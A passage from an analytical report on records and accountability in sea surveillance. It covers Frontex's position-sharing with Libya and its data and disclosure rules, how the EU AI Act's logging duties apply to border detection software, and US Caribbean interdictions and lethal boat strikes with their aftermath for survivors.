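| Serious incident reports | The Fundamental Rights Officer | Most stay internal; released copies have passages blacked out |
| Body-camera recordings | National authorities | Some states delete them after fifteen days |

Data protection rules limit how long agencies can keep some of this material. Under the 2019 Frontex Regulation, the agency must generally delete personal data within 90 days of collection. A boat's position is not usually personal data, but a picture with a recognisable face is. Dawit, the Eritrean man whom Libyan forces caught on 30 July 2021, spent almost two months in prison. A lawyer who met him on his release would have had about a month to stop the deletion of any such picture taken that day. The rule prevents the agency from keeping files on migrants indefinitely, but it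 can also lead to the deletion of evidence of what happened to them.

The regulation also influences what staff record. Its opening chapter, *European Border and Coast Guard*, defines an incident as a situation relating to illegal immigration, cross-border crime or a risk to migrants' lives near the external borders. Sinking dinghies and interceptions both fit this definition. The definition doesn't mention violence by a coast guard, so a database entry can be complete under it and still omit a beating, which would appear only if someone also filed a serious incident report.

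### Positions sent to Libya

Internal papers show about 2,200 emails in which Frontex gave boat positions to Libyan bodies. One sighting can lead to several emails, so this is not a count of boats, but it shows that Frontex routinely passed on positions. Frontex does not dispute the practice and says the law obliges it to alert the responsible centre. It told Özlem Demirel, a German member of the European Parliament, that informing only state coordination centres, including Libya's, "prevents confusion, duplication, or unsafe responses". That is a fair reason for having one coordinator but a poor reason for leaving out a charity ship that is closer than any patrol boat, unless the coordinator then calls that ship.

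Frontex has also given Demirel newer figures, which Monroy (2026) reports in *Sea-Watch recovers drowned people in the Mediterranean and criticises EU*. Frontex sent the Tripoli centre 484 notices of sightings in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, while the number of people whom Libyan forces intercepted rose by only about a quarter. Monroy describes a sharp increase in information-sharing, which is right for 2025, but the pace was much slower in 2026, when Frontex had sent 158 notices by August.

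The same answer covers how often Libyan boats picked up the people Frontex had seen. They did so in almost half of 450 sightings in 2021, 16 to 23% of sightings between 2022 and 2024, and about a third of 704 sightings in 2025. For 2026, Monroy gives 106 interceptions out of 158 sightings and calls this almost half, although it is two thirds. The most likely explanation is that 158 is the number of notices to Tripoli and that Frontex made somewhat more than 212 sightings. It would then have notified Tripoli of nearly three quarters of its sightings, close to the 69% in 2025.

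Frontex's share for 2021 is close to the 44% that follows from Human Rights Watch's estimate, so the critics had measured the overlap between sightings and interceptions fairly accurately from outside the agency. But between 2022 and 2024, at least three quarters of sightings did not end in a Libyan interception, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the flights exist mainly to guide Libyan crews. Like the earlier counts, Frontex's figures don't show whether a patrol boat used the position it was sent.

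Frontex also defends itself by distinguishing the Libyan rescue centre, which it must alert, from the Libyan coastguard, with which it says it does not cooperate. European Press Prize's *Back Channel Cooperation*, a 2021 investigation by *Der Spiegel* and partners, found little difference between the two. Official documents placed the centre at Tripoli airport, but members of the coastguard said it was a small room with two computers at a naval base, staffed by coastguard officers. Massoud Abdalsamad, who headed both, said they were "one and the same".

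Three members of the Libyan coastguard independently told the reporters that Frontex staff also sent positions straight to officers over WhatsApp. *Der Spiegel* had screenshots, and one captain had received a photograph of a migrant boat taken from a Frontex plane. Leggeri, then the director, had told the European Parliament in March 2021 that Frontex had never directly cooperated with the coastguard. When the reporters confronted it, Frontex no longer explicitly denied direct contact. It said that it contacted everyone involved in an emergency to save lives, and that such messages were not formal contact. In a real emergency, messaging the captain of the nearest ship may well be the fastest way to get help. But an informal message can stay out of the agency's files, making it hard for its rights officer or a court to find out what it contained.

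In a more recent example, Monroy reports that in the radio recording Sea-Watch published of the Falcon 01 drone in September 2026, the pilot confirms having passed the rubber boat's position to the Libyan coastguard. This makes it much more likely that the patrol boat found the people through Frontex, though its crew could already have had the position.

### Maydays without course or speed

In January 2026 the German newspaper *nd* and Sea-Watch published research showing that some Frontex mayday relays gave a boat's position, description and estimated number of passengers but left out its course and speed. Frontex sent one such relay on 5 July 2025 for a boat carrying about 40 people, and another on 12 July for a boat carrying about 75. Both times a Sea-Watch plane asked for the missing details on the emergency channel and got no answer. The charity ships *Solidaire* and *Ocean Viking* set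 off for the positions, but Libyan crews reached both boats first.

The omission matters because a boat under way soon leaves the position given in the relay. If the boat can do at most five knots and a rescue ship needs three hours to arrive, then without a course the boat could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of that position, an area of about 707 square nautical miles. If the relay gives the course to within ten degrees on either side and a speed between four and five knots, the search area shrinks to about 14 square nautical miles.

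Frontex gave Demirel and *nd* different explanations for the same two calls, though both could be true. It told Demirel that a mayday always contains all relevant and available information, including course and speed, unless the crew could not determine them reliably or the situation did not meet the criteria for an emergency. The second exception makes little sense for a boat about which the crew had just sent a mayday. Frontex told *nd* that course and speed were not part of the standard information a relay requires.

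Critics suspect that Libyan officials received the course and speed. Frontex's own account of its procedure supports this inference, since staff in Warsaw note both details and send them to the rescue centre. The emails of 5 and 12 July would show whether the officials received them.

Frontex said it could not look further into the two incidents because it neither records its radio communications nor makes transcripts. Large merchant ships must carry a recorder that captures radio traffic on the bridge, so a freighter that hears a Frontex mayday may have a recording of it until the recorder overwrites it. An agency that relies on its maydays as proof that it saves lives has good reason to record them.

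### What crews saw and what they reported

Records can also be wrong because staff don't write down what they saw. The EU's anti-fraud office investigated Frontex's conduct in the Aegean, and Leggeri resigned in 2022 after its report. According to Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, the report documented a pattern of Frontex aircraft filming Greek coastguard pushbacks and staff then reporting them inaccurately or not at all. Managers tolerated under-reporting and kept the Fundamental Rights Officer at the time away from incident reports. This is some of the strongest evidence against the agency, because the investigators worked for the EU and could read its files. It also shows that an empty incident database doesn't prove nothing happened.

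In the central Mediterranean files, some staff did report what they saw. Serious incident reports describe Libyan crews beating people while Frontex watched from the air. Frontex answers that it has no control over Libyan forces, and a plane can't stop a beating. But the reports are also evidence of what Frontex knew when it next sent a boat's position. An official who has read about beatings during earlier interceptions can't claim to know of the abuse only from campaigners. Fayol and Harari add that Abd al-Rahman al-Milad, a commander whom the UN had sanctioned over human trafficking, had long led forces that appear as rescuers in Operation Irini's files.

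Agencies still write such reports, and the public still learns of them mostly through journalists. On 8 October 2026, EUobserver reported that an internal fundamental-rights report described an interception on 19 June. The internal report was therefore written within four months of the interception, about half the time the Fundamental Rights Office took in the case of the October 2025 shooting. A week before the EUobserver article, activists in Brussels had presented what they called new evidence that Frontex gives Libya surveillance data for interceptions, according to the Associated Press report *EU officials meet to strengthen border agency as activists sue* (Mcneil, 2026).

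### Who may see the files

EU law gives EU citizens, residents and organisations registered in a member state a right to request documents that EU bodies hold. Frontex must normally answer within fifteen working days. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court. A survivor in a Libyan detention centre has no such right, so in practice a charity, journalist or lawyer in Europe has to make the request.

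An EU agency can refuse to release a document under several exceptions, and for most of them it must consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest the exception protects. The public security exception requires no such weighing, so if release would undermine security, the agency must withhold the document, however important it is to finding out how someone died. Courts also give the agency wide discretion in judging that risk.

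Sea-Watch tested this after Frontex refused to release its records of 30 July 2021, the day a Frontex drone flew over the wooden fishing boat. In April 2024, in *Sea-Watch v Frontex*, the General Court accepted broad security grounds for the refusal but faulted the agency over more than 100 undisclosed photographs. A charity can contest the withholding of a photograph only if it knows the photograph exists, so it needs an accurate list of the agency's documents.

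Frontex's security argument is credible. Smugglers could use flight schedules and camera ranges to choose a time and route, and Liminal has shown that outsiders can work out a drone's minimum ranges from released images and flight data. But the argument is weaker for older documents and for some types of information. Smugglers could learn little about today's patrols from a 2021 flight track, especially if the aircraft broadcast its position at the time. They would learn nothing about a camera from the time of an email or the name of the centre that received it. Frontex could release these details and black out the rest.

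EU bodies must let the European Ombudsman's staff inspect their documents, including those the public cannot see. In July 2023, after the trawler *Adriana* sank, Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into Frontex's role in sea rescue. Journalists had published conflicting times for the agency's offers to help, but her staff could read the messages themselves. They found that Frontex had offered Greece aerial help four times and received no answer. Under its rules, the agency needed Greek permission to return to the *Adriana*.

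O'Reilly concluded in February 2024 that Frontex had followed the rules, but that the rules left it too dependent on national authorities to meet its own duty to protect life. She wanted clearer guidance on maydays and a larger role for the agency's rights monitors in emergencies. She also suggested that Frontex end or suspend its work with national authorities that fail in their rescue duties, or explain publicly why it was continuing. Her conclusions did not bind Frontex, and she had no power to search the Greek coastguard's files, which could have shown why nobody answered.

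The Fundamental Rights Officer, Jonas Grimheden, has the best access. The 2019 regulation allows him to investigate any of Frontex's activities and visit its operations. He can advise the director to suspend an operation, but the director decides. Frontex's *2025 in brief* reports 70 people in his office, including 54 monitors who worked in 26 countries, and 114 complaints during the year. Because of this access, his office's report on the October 2025 shooting contained facts that no flight track could reveal, such as Malta's request to the plane.

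Like the Ombudsman, he depends on member states for their emails, though he can read Frontex's. He proposed being allowed to refer complaints about national officers directly to national complaints bodies. Some governments' representatives on Frontex's management board objected, according to eucrim's *Annual Report 2025*, which summarises a report by the agency's Consultative Forum, through which outside organisations advise on rights. The proposal is still pending.

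National monitoring might fill part of this gap. EU countries had until mid-June 2026 to set up independent bodies to monitor fundamental rights at their borders. In October, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Gaps persist in fundamental rights monitoring and investigations of rights violations* (2026) found that several were not yet fully in place and only a few had begun monitoring. It also found continuing gaps in how states investigate alleged violations.

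### Would the AI Act keep a log?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they run. Those who use such a system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include border control.

Such a log could be valuable for a search at sea. Suppose that software marks a boat at 03:12 and an operator opens the picture at 03:31. If the system logs both times, an investigator can show that the information was in the control room for nineteen minutes before anyone looked. The treaties leave it unclear whether a state knows about a boat during such a delay, but the log would at least settle how long the delay lasted.

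Whether the duty covers detection software depends on point 7 of Annex III, which lists systems that public authorities or EU agencies use in migration, asylum or border control for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except to check travel documents. Any one of these uses is enough. Software that marks heads in the water or counts the people on a dinghy detects natural persons, even if it never identifies them, so it is high-risk on the plain text.

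Software that labels only vessels is harder to classify under the Act. It literally detects boats, but a border agency looks for rubber boats only because people are in them, so the system's purpose could reasonably be read as finding people. However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose mainly by what its supplier specifies, and a company that sells a general tool for monitoring shipping could say that it never meant the tool to find people. An agency that adapts the tool to look for migrants may take on the supplier's duties itself, but someone would first have to establish that it had adapted the tool.

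A system on the list also escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that puts boxes on a screen for an officer to check should not qualify, because if it misses a boat, an officer may never look, which is a significant risk to the people aboard. A supplier could still argue that any such software is only preparatory. The Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, which could matter for aircraft on naval operations.

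An agency might also say it uses the software for rescue, not border control. Point 7 would then not apply, but another part of the annex covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities among them. Software that ranked boats by how urgently they needed help would probably fall under that part, while software that only marked boats would not. Frontex flies for both purposes at once, so it would struggle to avoid point 7 by calling a patrol a rescue flight.

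Even where the Act applies, it would give outsiders little information. Authorities register high-risk systems for border control in a section of the EU database that the public can't see. The logging rules are general and don't require logs to include every alert an operator dismissed. No log can list the boats the software missed, which only the stored video could reveal. For systems already on the market, the Act as adopted in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless a significant change in design brings the date forward.

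### The Frontex proposal of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation for Frontex, which Parliament and the national governments must now negotiate. The Commission's *Commission proposes a stronger Frontex* (2026) describes the aim as making the agency the EU's central actor for protecting external borders and organising returns (deportations). Most of the criticism concerns deportation, but the proposal would also change who owns surveillance equipment, what data Frontex may hold and with whom it may share them.

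*EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Frontex would gain wider powers to buy, lease and co-own equipment, and could buy jointly with member states, including digital and AI-enabled tools. This could improve the records. If Frontex owned the camera and the software, an EU body would hold the footage and logs, the rights officer would not need to ask a ministry for them, and requests would fall under one access law. A joint contract could also require every supplier to log alerts and keep them for a year. But the power to buy such tools does not create a duty to log anything, and moving files from Athens or Valletta to Warsaw would not make them easier to see if Frontex refused to release them on security grounds.

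The proposal would also change EUROSUR, the system through which Frontex and national border authorities exchange surveillance information. The regulation currently allows only one kind of personal data in the shared European picture, ship and aircraft identification numbers. Under the proposal, Frontex could process other personal data in exceptional cases, including facial images and people's age, gender and physical and mental state, according to EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), a guest article by a campaign coalition. The article quotes the proposal as allowing this in "situations posing imminent threat to the integrity of the external borders". Frontex could therefore collect someone's facial image because a crossing looked threatening, but it is not clear that it could keep the same image because the person was in danger.

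Sharing data with countries outside the EU raises the most serious question. Monroy (2026) reports in *New action plan for more Frontex and "crisis response"* that in September the Commission announced a plan to extend EUROSUR to such countries. Under Article 89 of the present regulation, a safeguard that has received too little attention, EUROSUR exchanges must not give a non-EU country data that could be used to identify people or groups at serious risk of torture or inhuman treatment.

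Critics could argue that a position, a time and "rubber boat, 65 people" identify a group well enough for a patrol boat to find it, and that this is the only kind of identification that matters at sea. Frontex could reply that identifying people means learning who they are, and that an alert under the rescue treaties is not a EUROSUR exchange. The second reply is stronger, but it holds only while Frontex sends positions to Libya as rescue alerts. If Libya or another country with similar detention centres received a standing feed of sightings, Frontex could no longer say that it sent each sighting as an emergency message.

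Articles 63 to 65 of the proposal also give Frontex an express legal basis for technical and operational help to non-EU countries with deportations. Salzano (2026), in *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation*, warns that member states may base this cooperation on memoranda of understanding or other non-binding arrangements, which weaken parliamentary scrutiny. These documents are often hard to obtain. She notes that the proposal leaves in place many of the serious shortcomings that the Commission's own evaluation found in how Frontex works. Amnesty International USA (2026) objects that the proposal would expand the agency's powers beyond the EU without expanding its human rights obligations.

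Parliament could fix several of the gaps with modest amendments. It could require Frontex to record its radio calls, and to enter in JORA the time of each alert and the names of its recipients. It could also require the agency to keep video of any interception until the Fundamental Rights Officer has decided whether to investigate, even if the 90 days have passed. These rules would cost little and would not reveal to smugglers where the aircraft fly. They would also protect Frontex when it has done its job, because it could prove that it had called the nearest ship.

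## The Caribbean: interdictions, boat strikes and official accounts

Outsiders have less information about what happens at sea in the Caribbean than in the central Mediterranean. Charities don't fly regular patrols there, and most of what the public knows comes from press releases, short edited videos and what officials choose to tell reporters. The response to a sighting also differs. If a US aircraft finds a migrant boat, a Coast Guard cutter usually takes the people aboard and sends them back. Since September 2025, if the aircraft finds a boat that the government suspects of carrying drugs, the military may blow it up.

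### Migrants, from 1981 to the present

In September 1981 President Reagan ordered the Coast Guard to stop boats bringing migrants from Haiti, and Haiti's government agreed to take the passengers back. Immigration officers sailed on the cutters to look for refugees. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Coast Guard stopped 22,940 Haitians between 1981 and 1990, and the officers thought eleven of them qualified to apply for asylum. After the 1991 coup, officers screened Haitians on land, at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, and found that more than 10,000 had a credible fear of return. The share who passed screening rose from about one in 2,000 to more than a quarter. Haiti had become more dangerous, but the size of the rise also suggests that the interviews on the cutters had been a poor way to find refugees.

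President Bush stopped the screening interviews in May 1992, and the Supreme Court upheld returns without them in *Sale*. Bush's order let the Attorney General spare a refugee from return "in his unreviewable discretion". Fear screening at sea has therefore been a policy that a president can change without Congress's approval.

For years the Coast Guard brought Cubans it picked up at sea to Florida. In the summer of 1994 more than 30,000 left on rafts, and President Clinton sent them to Guantánamo. The following May the United States began returning Cubans it stopped at sea, while letting most of those who reached land stay. In January 2017 President Obama ended the exception for those who reached land. Dominican migrants mostly cross the Mona Passage, the strait between their country and Puerto Rico, and those stopped at sea are usually sent straight back unless prosecutors want to charge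 them.

Stephen Legomsky, an American law professor, described in 2006 how the fear screening then worked. Crews did not ask Haitians why they had left, so a Haitian had to show fear unprompted, which lawyers called the "shout test". Cubans had more chance to speak. An asylum officer interviewed those who passed this stage, and anyone the officer believed went to Guantánamo for a fuller interview. The government would not let the people it recognised there as refugees into the United States, so they waited for another country to take them.

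The shout test favours people who understand the crew and are well enough to speak up, which may not be true of someone just pulled off a sinking boat. It also leaves outsiders little to check. The Coast Guard usually mentions food, water and medical care in its press releases, but not whether anyone asked for protection. Its crews stopped 6,182 Cubans and 7,175 Haitians in the year to September 2022, up from 838 and 1,527 the year before, but these totals don't show how many were afraid to go back.

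This history complicates the argument that remote surveillance erodes the ban on returning people to persecution. A cutter's crew has full physical control of the people it takes aboard, the kind of control that made Italy responsible in *Hirsi*. Yet in 1992, long before it had drones over the Caribbean, the United States weakened these people's protection by deciding that the ban did not apply at sea.

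### A capsize in the Mona Passage

Several kinds of aircraft guide the cutters. The Coast Guard flies patrol planes and helicopters and launches small ScanEagle drones from its largest cutters. Customs and Border Protection has its own patrol planes and the Guardian, a maritime version of the Predator drone. The Navy also uses sail-driven boats for surveillance.

None of these raised the alarm in the worst recent case in the strait. MarineLink's *USCG Rescues 40, Recover 2 Dead off Mona Island* (2026) gives the Coast Guard's first account. A makeshift boat capsized at about 11 p.m. on Sunday 27 September 2026, roughly ten miles off Mona Island. Survivors said a fight had broken out, someone had badly injured people with a machete, and others had jumped into the sea and tried to swim to the island. Nobody had a life jacket. The Coast Guard heard about it around noon on Monday, when the merchant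 ship *Tripiti* reported pulling four people from the water.

Thirteen hours had passed by then. Night explains some of the delay, since heads in dark water are the hardest targets for any sensor. After the call, a cutter, aircraft from two Coast Guard air stations, the border agency, the Dominican Air Force and Puerto Rican police and rangers joined the search. By Tuesday rescuers had found 49 of the 62 people alive and recovered three bodies, as Coto (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *More survivors and victims found after boat carrying 62 capsizes*. Most of those aboard were Dominican, and officials believed that two were Haitian. The Coast Guard stopped searching for the last ten after four days, according to Vasquez (2026) in *Search for 10 Missing People Halted After Boat Sinking Near Puerto Rico*.

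These reports agree, but their agreement adds little evidence because their main facts all come from the Coast Guard. ABC News' *3 dead, 10 missing after makeshift vessel capsizes near Puerto Rican island* (2026) also relies on the Coast Guard. The public hears the survivors' accounts mainly through a spokesman, who told Coto that he didn't know what had set off the attack.

A week later the cutter *Winslow Griesser* and two Dominican Navy vessels took all 61 people off a sinking boat about 12 nautical miles northwest of Cabo Cabrón, on the Dominican coast. Seapower Magazine's *Coast Guard, Dominican Republic Navy rescue 61 alien migrants from sinking vessel* (2026), which reprints the Coast Guard's release, records that the Dominican Navy received everyone at the scene. The Dominican Republic was the natural place to take them because it was so close, and for most Dominicans aboard it was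 a quick way home. But if anyone aboard was Haitian or had a reason to fear the Dominican authorities, a transfer between boats gave them very little time to say so.

### From boardings to air strikes

Until September 2025, the US responded to suspected drug boats much as it did to migrant boats. The military found and tracked the boat, a Coast Guard team boarded it, and any crew and cocaine went to court. The Coast Guard has kept boarding boats during the strike campaign. Boarding a boat shows whether the suspicion was right. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, has cited Coast Guard figures according to which between a fifth and a quarter of the boats it boards carry no drugs. If the military were wrong as often, at least fourteen of its first 74 strikes would have hit boats with no drugs aboard. The military's intelligence may be more accurate, but a strike usually destroys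 the cargo that would show whether it is.

A strike in the Caribbean on 5 December 2026 killed two people and brought the Associated Press count to at least 248 dead, according to Williams (2026), in *U.S. Caribbean Boat Strike Kills Two as Toll Nears 250*. It was probably the 74th strike, because Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) listed the previous one, on 30 November, as the 73rd that the military had disclosed. Other counts are slightly higher. The news agency UPI had reached 249 by 30 November, and DeCamp (2026), in *US Military Executes Two People in Caribbean Boat Strike*, for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, put the total above 250. Counts can differ because some strikes leave people missing at sea, and not everyone immediately counts them as dead.

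The campaign has slowed. News reports collected by Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm from military action, show 66 strikes by 21 June 2026, so only about eight followed in the next five and a half months.

Southern Command's announcements give very few details about individual boats. For both 30 November and 5 December, it described a "go-fast vessel" on "established narco-trafficking routes" and said "confirmed intelligence" had shown that the vessel was involved in trafficking. Inquisitr noted that the command did not give the names, nationalities or exact position of the six people it killed on 30 November. DeCamp writes that the Pentagon has offered no evidence for any of the boats. The Associated Press says the administration has offered "little evidence" that the dead were "narcoterrorists".

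The military publishes video, usually a few seconds of a boat moving and then exploding. The clips show that its sensors were following the boat at the moment of the strike. They rarely include what the cameras captured in the minutes before the strike or in the minutes after it, when people may have been in the water.

### People left in the water

The table lists the strikes for which officials or reporters have described survivors in some detail.

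| Strike | Survivors of the first blast | What the United States did | Known outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025, Caribbean | 2 | Struck again after about 45 minutes | Both killed | Press reports, confirmed by the White House |
| 16 October 2025, Caribbean | 2 | Picked them up | Sent to Colombia and Ecuador, where the authorities freed them | Official statements and reporting |
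| 27 October 2025, eastern Pacific | 1 | Alerted Mexico | Not found | Reporting |
| 30 December 2025, eastern Pacific | 8 | Called the Coast Guard | Not found | Official timeline that reporters obtained |
| January 2026, Pacific | 1 | Called the Coast Guard | Not found | Official timeline that reporters obtained |
| February 2026 | 1 | Called the Coast Guard; Ecuador took over | No outcome published by 17 February | Official statements |
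| 19 March 2026, eastern Pacific | 3 left adrift | Called the Coast Guard | One alive, two bodies | Official statements; reporters linked them to the strike |
| May 2026, two strikes | 3 | Called the Coast Guard; Mexico received the alert | Not found | Reporting |
| 16 June 2026, eastern Pacific | 2 | Called the Coast Guard | Search suspended after a day | Official statements |
| 21 June 2026, Caribbean | 6 | Called the Coast Guard; Venezuela took over | No outcome published by 26 June | Official statements |

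The list is incomplete. CBS News' *Death toll from U.S. boat strikes on alleged drug boats climbs* (2026) counted at least 22 people who had survived a first strike and then died or disappeared by 29 May, but the rows up to that date account for only 18. CBS knew of only three survivors who had been rescued.

The first strike produced the clearest evidence that the military had seen people in distress. It killed nine of the eleven people aboard. Turse (2025) reported in *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* that the other two held on to the wreckage for about 45 minutes until Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered a second strike that killed them. The White House confirmed the second strike after the press revealed it.

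Members of Congress watched the full video behind closed doors in December 2025 and described it differently. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the men had been trying to right a boat still loaded with drugs. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said he saw two people in clear distress on a wrecked boat with no means of moving. Both descriptions could be true, since shipwrecked people have reason to right their boat whatever is in it. The public cannot judge because the Pentagon has not released the full video.

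After a strike on a semi-submersible on 16 October, US forces rescued the two survivors. President Trump said they would face "detention and prosecution", but their home countries released them without charge. The New York Times (2026) reported that officials have instructions to send any rescued survivor home or to a third country, so that no US court can demand the evidence behind the strikes. Pentagon lawyers had asked about sending two survivors to a prison in El Salvador. If this reporting is right, the government faces a legal risk whenever it rescues survivors that it would not face if they drowned.

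### Forty-five hours on 30 December

On 30 December 2025, US forces sank three boats about 400 nautical miles southwest of the Mexico-Guatemala border. Eight men jumped into the sea. Southern Command did not announce the strike until the next afternoon, when it said it had "immediately notified" the Coast Guard. Researchers at Airwars noticed that the released video showed daylight, so almost a day must have passed between the strike and the first public mention of a search. They began looking for rescue aircraft in public flight-tracking data.

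McCluskey and Turse (2026) published the result, a joint investigation by Airwars and the news site The Intercept. The tracks showed no Coast Guard plane heading for the area for nearly two days, and the Coast Guard then gave the reporters its own timeline, which agreed. Investigators in the Mediterranean rarely get that kind of official confirmation. All times here are Pacific:

- 30 December, 1:40 p.m.: Southern Command reports people in distress. The Coast Guard starts calling rescue centres in four countries and eight commercial ships within 200 nautical miles.
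- 31 December, 6:44 a.m.: the container ship *Maersk Eureka*, the only one to respond, reaches the last known position and finds nothing.
- 31 December, 9:19 a.m.: a C-130 search plane leaves Sacramento, California, for Costa Rica, where it refuels and the crew rests.
- 1 January, 10:18 a.m.: the plane reaches the search area, 44 hours and 38 minutes after the report.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard suspends search for individuals in the Pacific Ocean* (2026) presents the same events more favourably. The service says it coordinated "more than 65 hours of search efforts". That figure seems to cover the whole operation, including the 17 hours before any ship arrived and the night the crew spent in Costa Rica, because 65 hours after the first report was about 6:40 a.m. on 2 January, the day the search ended. The Coast Guard also attributes the shortage of aircraft and ships to distance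 and range, which is a fair but partial explanation.

The Coast Guard said that the search covered more than 1,090 nautical miles without a sighting. The search formula used earlier for patrol flights gives a rough estimate of its chance of success. Suppose that a lookout can reliably spot a swimmer within a strip a fifth of a nautical mile wide, and that the men could have drifted anywhere within 20 nautical miles after two days. The search then swept about 218 of 1,257 square nautical miles and had roughly a 16% chance of finding any one man still afloat. If the Coast Guard meant square nautical miles, the chance was about 58%.

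By then it probably made no difference, because the men had jumped into nine-foot waves and 40-knot winds, and experts told McCluskey and Turse that they had probably died within minutes. Even a plane waiting in Costa Rica would have needed almost three hours to reach them. Only a nearby ship or a raft dropped immediately could have given them a real chance. In January Southern Command gave The Intercept figures that raised its toll for the day from three to eleven.

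McCluskey and Turse call the searches "imitation rescue missions". An unnamed government official told them that Southern Command "doesn't want these people alive", and the command replied that it does not comment on speculation. The official also asked why nobody had moved rescue aircraft closer after months of strikes, but did not accuse the Coast Guard of stalling. That question is more damaging than the claim about motive because it doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. The military chose when and where to sink these three boats, whereas a coast guard can't know where the next migrant boat will capsize.

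The reporters compare the search with the one for a US marine who fell from the warship *Iwo Jima* in February 2026, when five Navy ships and ten aircraft took part. The comparison is slightly unfair because he fell from a ship in the middle of a fleet, but it shows what the United States can send when it has forces nearby.

The Coast Guard's next search was faster but no more successful. After Southern Command reported a person in distress on 23 January, a C-130 arrived in about 17 hours, searched for one hour and left for El Salvador to refuel. It returned about 51 hours after the first report, and the search ended that night.

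A strike on 19 March left three men adrift. The Coast Guard recovered one survivor and two bodies and handed them to Costa Rica. When McCluskey and Turse wrote, no search since mid-October had saved anyone. The Coast Guard did not mention the strike, and said only that it had heard of "three individuals in distress". The New York Times linked the rescue to the strike using the location, the timing and Southern Command's own announcement.

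### The six men of 21 June

The strike of 21 June 2026 took place in the Caribbean, although some news reports put it in the eastern Pacific. These include an early Associated Press report, *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026), and CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, June 21, 2026* (2026) places the boat on trafficking routes "in the Caribbean", and the Coast Guard's Atlantic command also spoke of six people in distress there. PBS later carried a version of the Associated Press story with the correct location.

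The mistake probably comes from the strike five days earlier, which did take place in the eastern Pacific and left one man dead and two survivors, according to a statement on DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service. Airwars also seems to have confused the two strikes. In its file on 21 June, it misquotes Southern Command as naming the eastern Pacific and lists one to three deaths, which fits the earlier strike but not one with two dead and six missing. The error matters because the location determines which country's rescue centre is responsible, and so whom a family should ask.

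That centre was Venezuela's. The Coast Guard announced that it had "assumed coordination" and referred journalists' questions there. Five days after the strike, Airwars had found no news of the six men and, following its usual method, presumed them dead.

Other searches have followed a similar pattern. In February the Coast Guard first said that it was supporting Ecuador's search for a survivor, then that it had only offered to. In May Mexico's navy told CBS that it had received an alert about the strikes, but it did not mention survivors, and the Coast Guard referred further questions to Mexico. Passing a case to the centre responsible for that area of sea is normal under the rescue treaties, and Frontex does the same when it alerts Tripoli. But Frontex finds boats that are already in trouble, whereas in these cases the observer put the people in the water and then had the best information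 about where they were.

### Armed conflict or law enforcement

President Trump says the United States is in an "armed conflict" with Latin American cartels. In an armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them, even if they are not about to attack anyone. The Justice Department set out the legal case in a classified opinion in 2025. The administration argues that drugs kill Americans on a scale that justifies military force. Critics answer that fentanyl, which causes most overdose deaths, usually comes overland from Mexico rather than on cocaine boats from South America.

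International courts recognise a conflict between a state and a private group only if the group is organised like an armed force and the violence between them is intense and prolonged. Some cartels might pass the first test, but the second is much harder to meet, because the crews aren't known to have fought US forces. The administration made its case for such a conflict harder in 2025, when it told Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits fighting without congressional approval to 60 days, because the boats could not endanger US personnel. A domestic statute and a treaty can use different tests, but it is still difficult to describe the same crews both as an enemy at war with the United States and as unable to hurt its forces.

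Outside armed conflict, the rules for police apply, and they allow lethal force only against an imminent threat. Legal specialists told The New York Times that the strikes are therefore extrajudicial killings, even if the dead were smugglers. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, used the same term after the June strike.

The United States has long denied that its duties under the UN covenant extend beyond its territory, so critics of the boat strikes must show that the victims were within its jurisdiction, as migrants' lawyers must in the Mediterranean. The critics have an easier case because the United States itself kills the people. They also have a regional precedent from 1999, when the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights ruled on Cuba's downing of two small planes flown by a Cuban-American group. Cuban fighter jets had shot down the planes over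 international waters in 1996, and the commission found that the victims had been under Cuba's authority although no Cuban official had touched them.

### What either side owes the shipwrecked

The legal dispute matters less for people in the water, because each position brings a duty towards them.

| Legal situation | The first strike | Attacking people in the water | Searching for them |
|---|---|---|---|
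| War between states | Lawful against enemy forces | Forbidden | Second Geneva Convention, Article 18: "all possible measures" |
| Conflict with an armed group (the government's position) | Lawful against its fighters | Forbidden | Common Article 3: the parties must collect and care for the shipwrecked |
| No armed conflict (the critics' position) | Unlawful without an imminent threat | Unlawful | Peacetime rescue treaties and the duty to protect life |

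Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions, sets the minimum standard for conflicts that are not between states. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an attack on survivors as its example of an order that no one may obey: "orders to fire upon the shipwrecked would be clearly illegal". Shipwrecked people lose this protection if they commit a hostile act. It therefore matters whether the two men on 2 September were trying to right the boat, though righting a capsized hull is a weak example of hostility.

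Article 18 sets out the most detailed duty to search. After each engagement, the parties must promptly do everything possible to find and pick up the wounded, sick and shipwrecked. Strictly, it applies only to wars between states, which a campaign against cartels is not. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to search as customary law in conflicts with armed groups too, so Article 18 is a fair standard for judging the government's conduct under its own legal theory.

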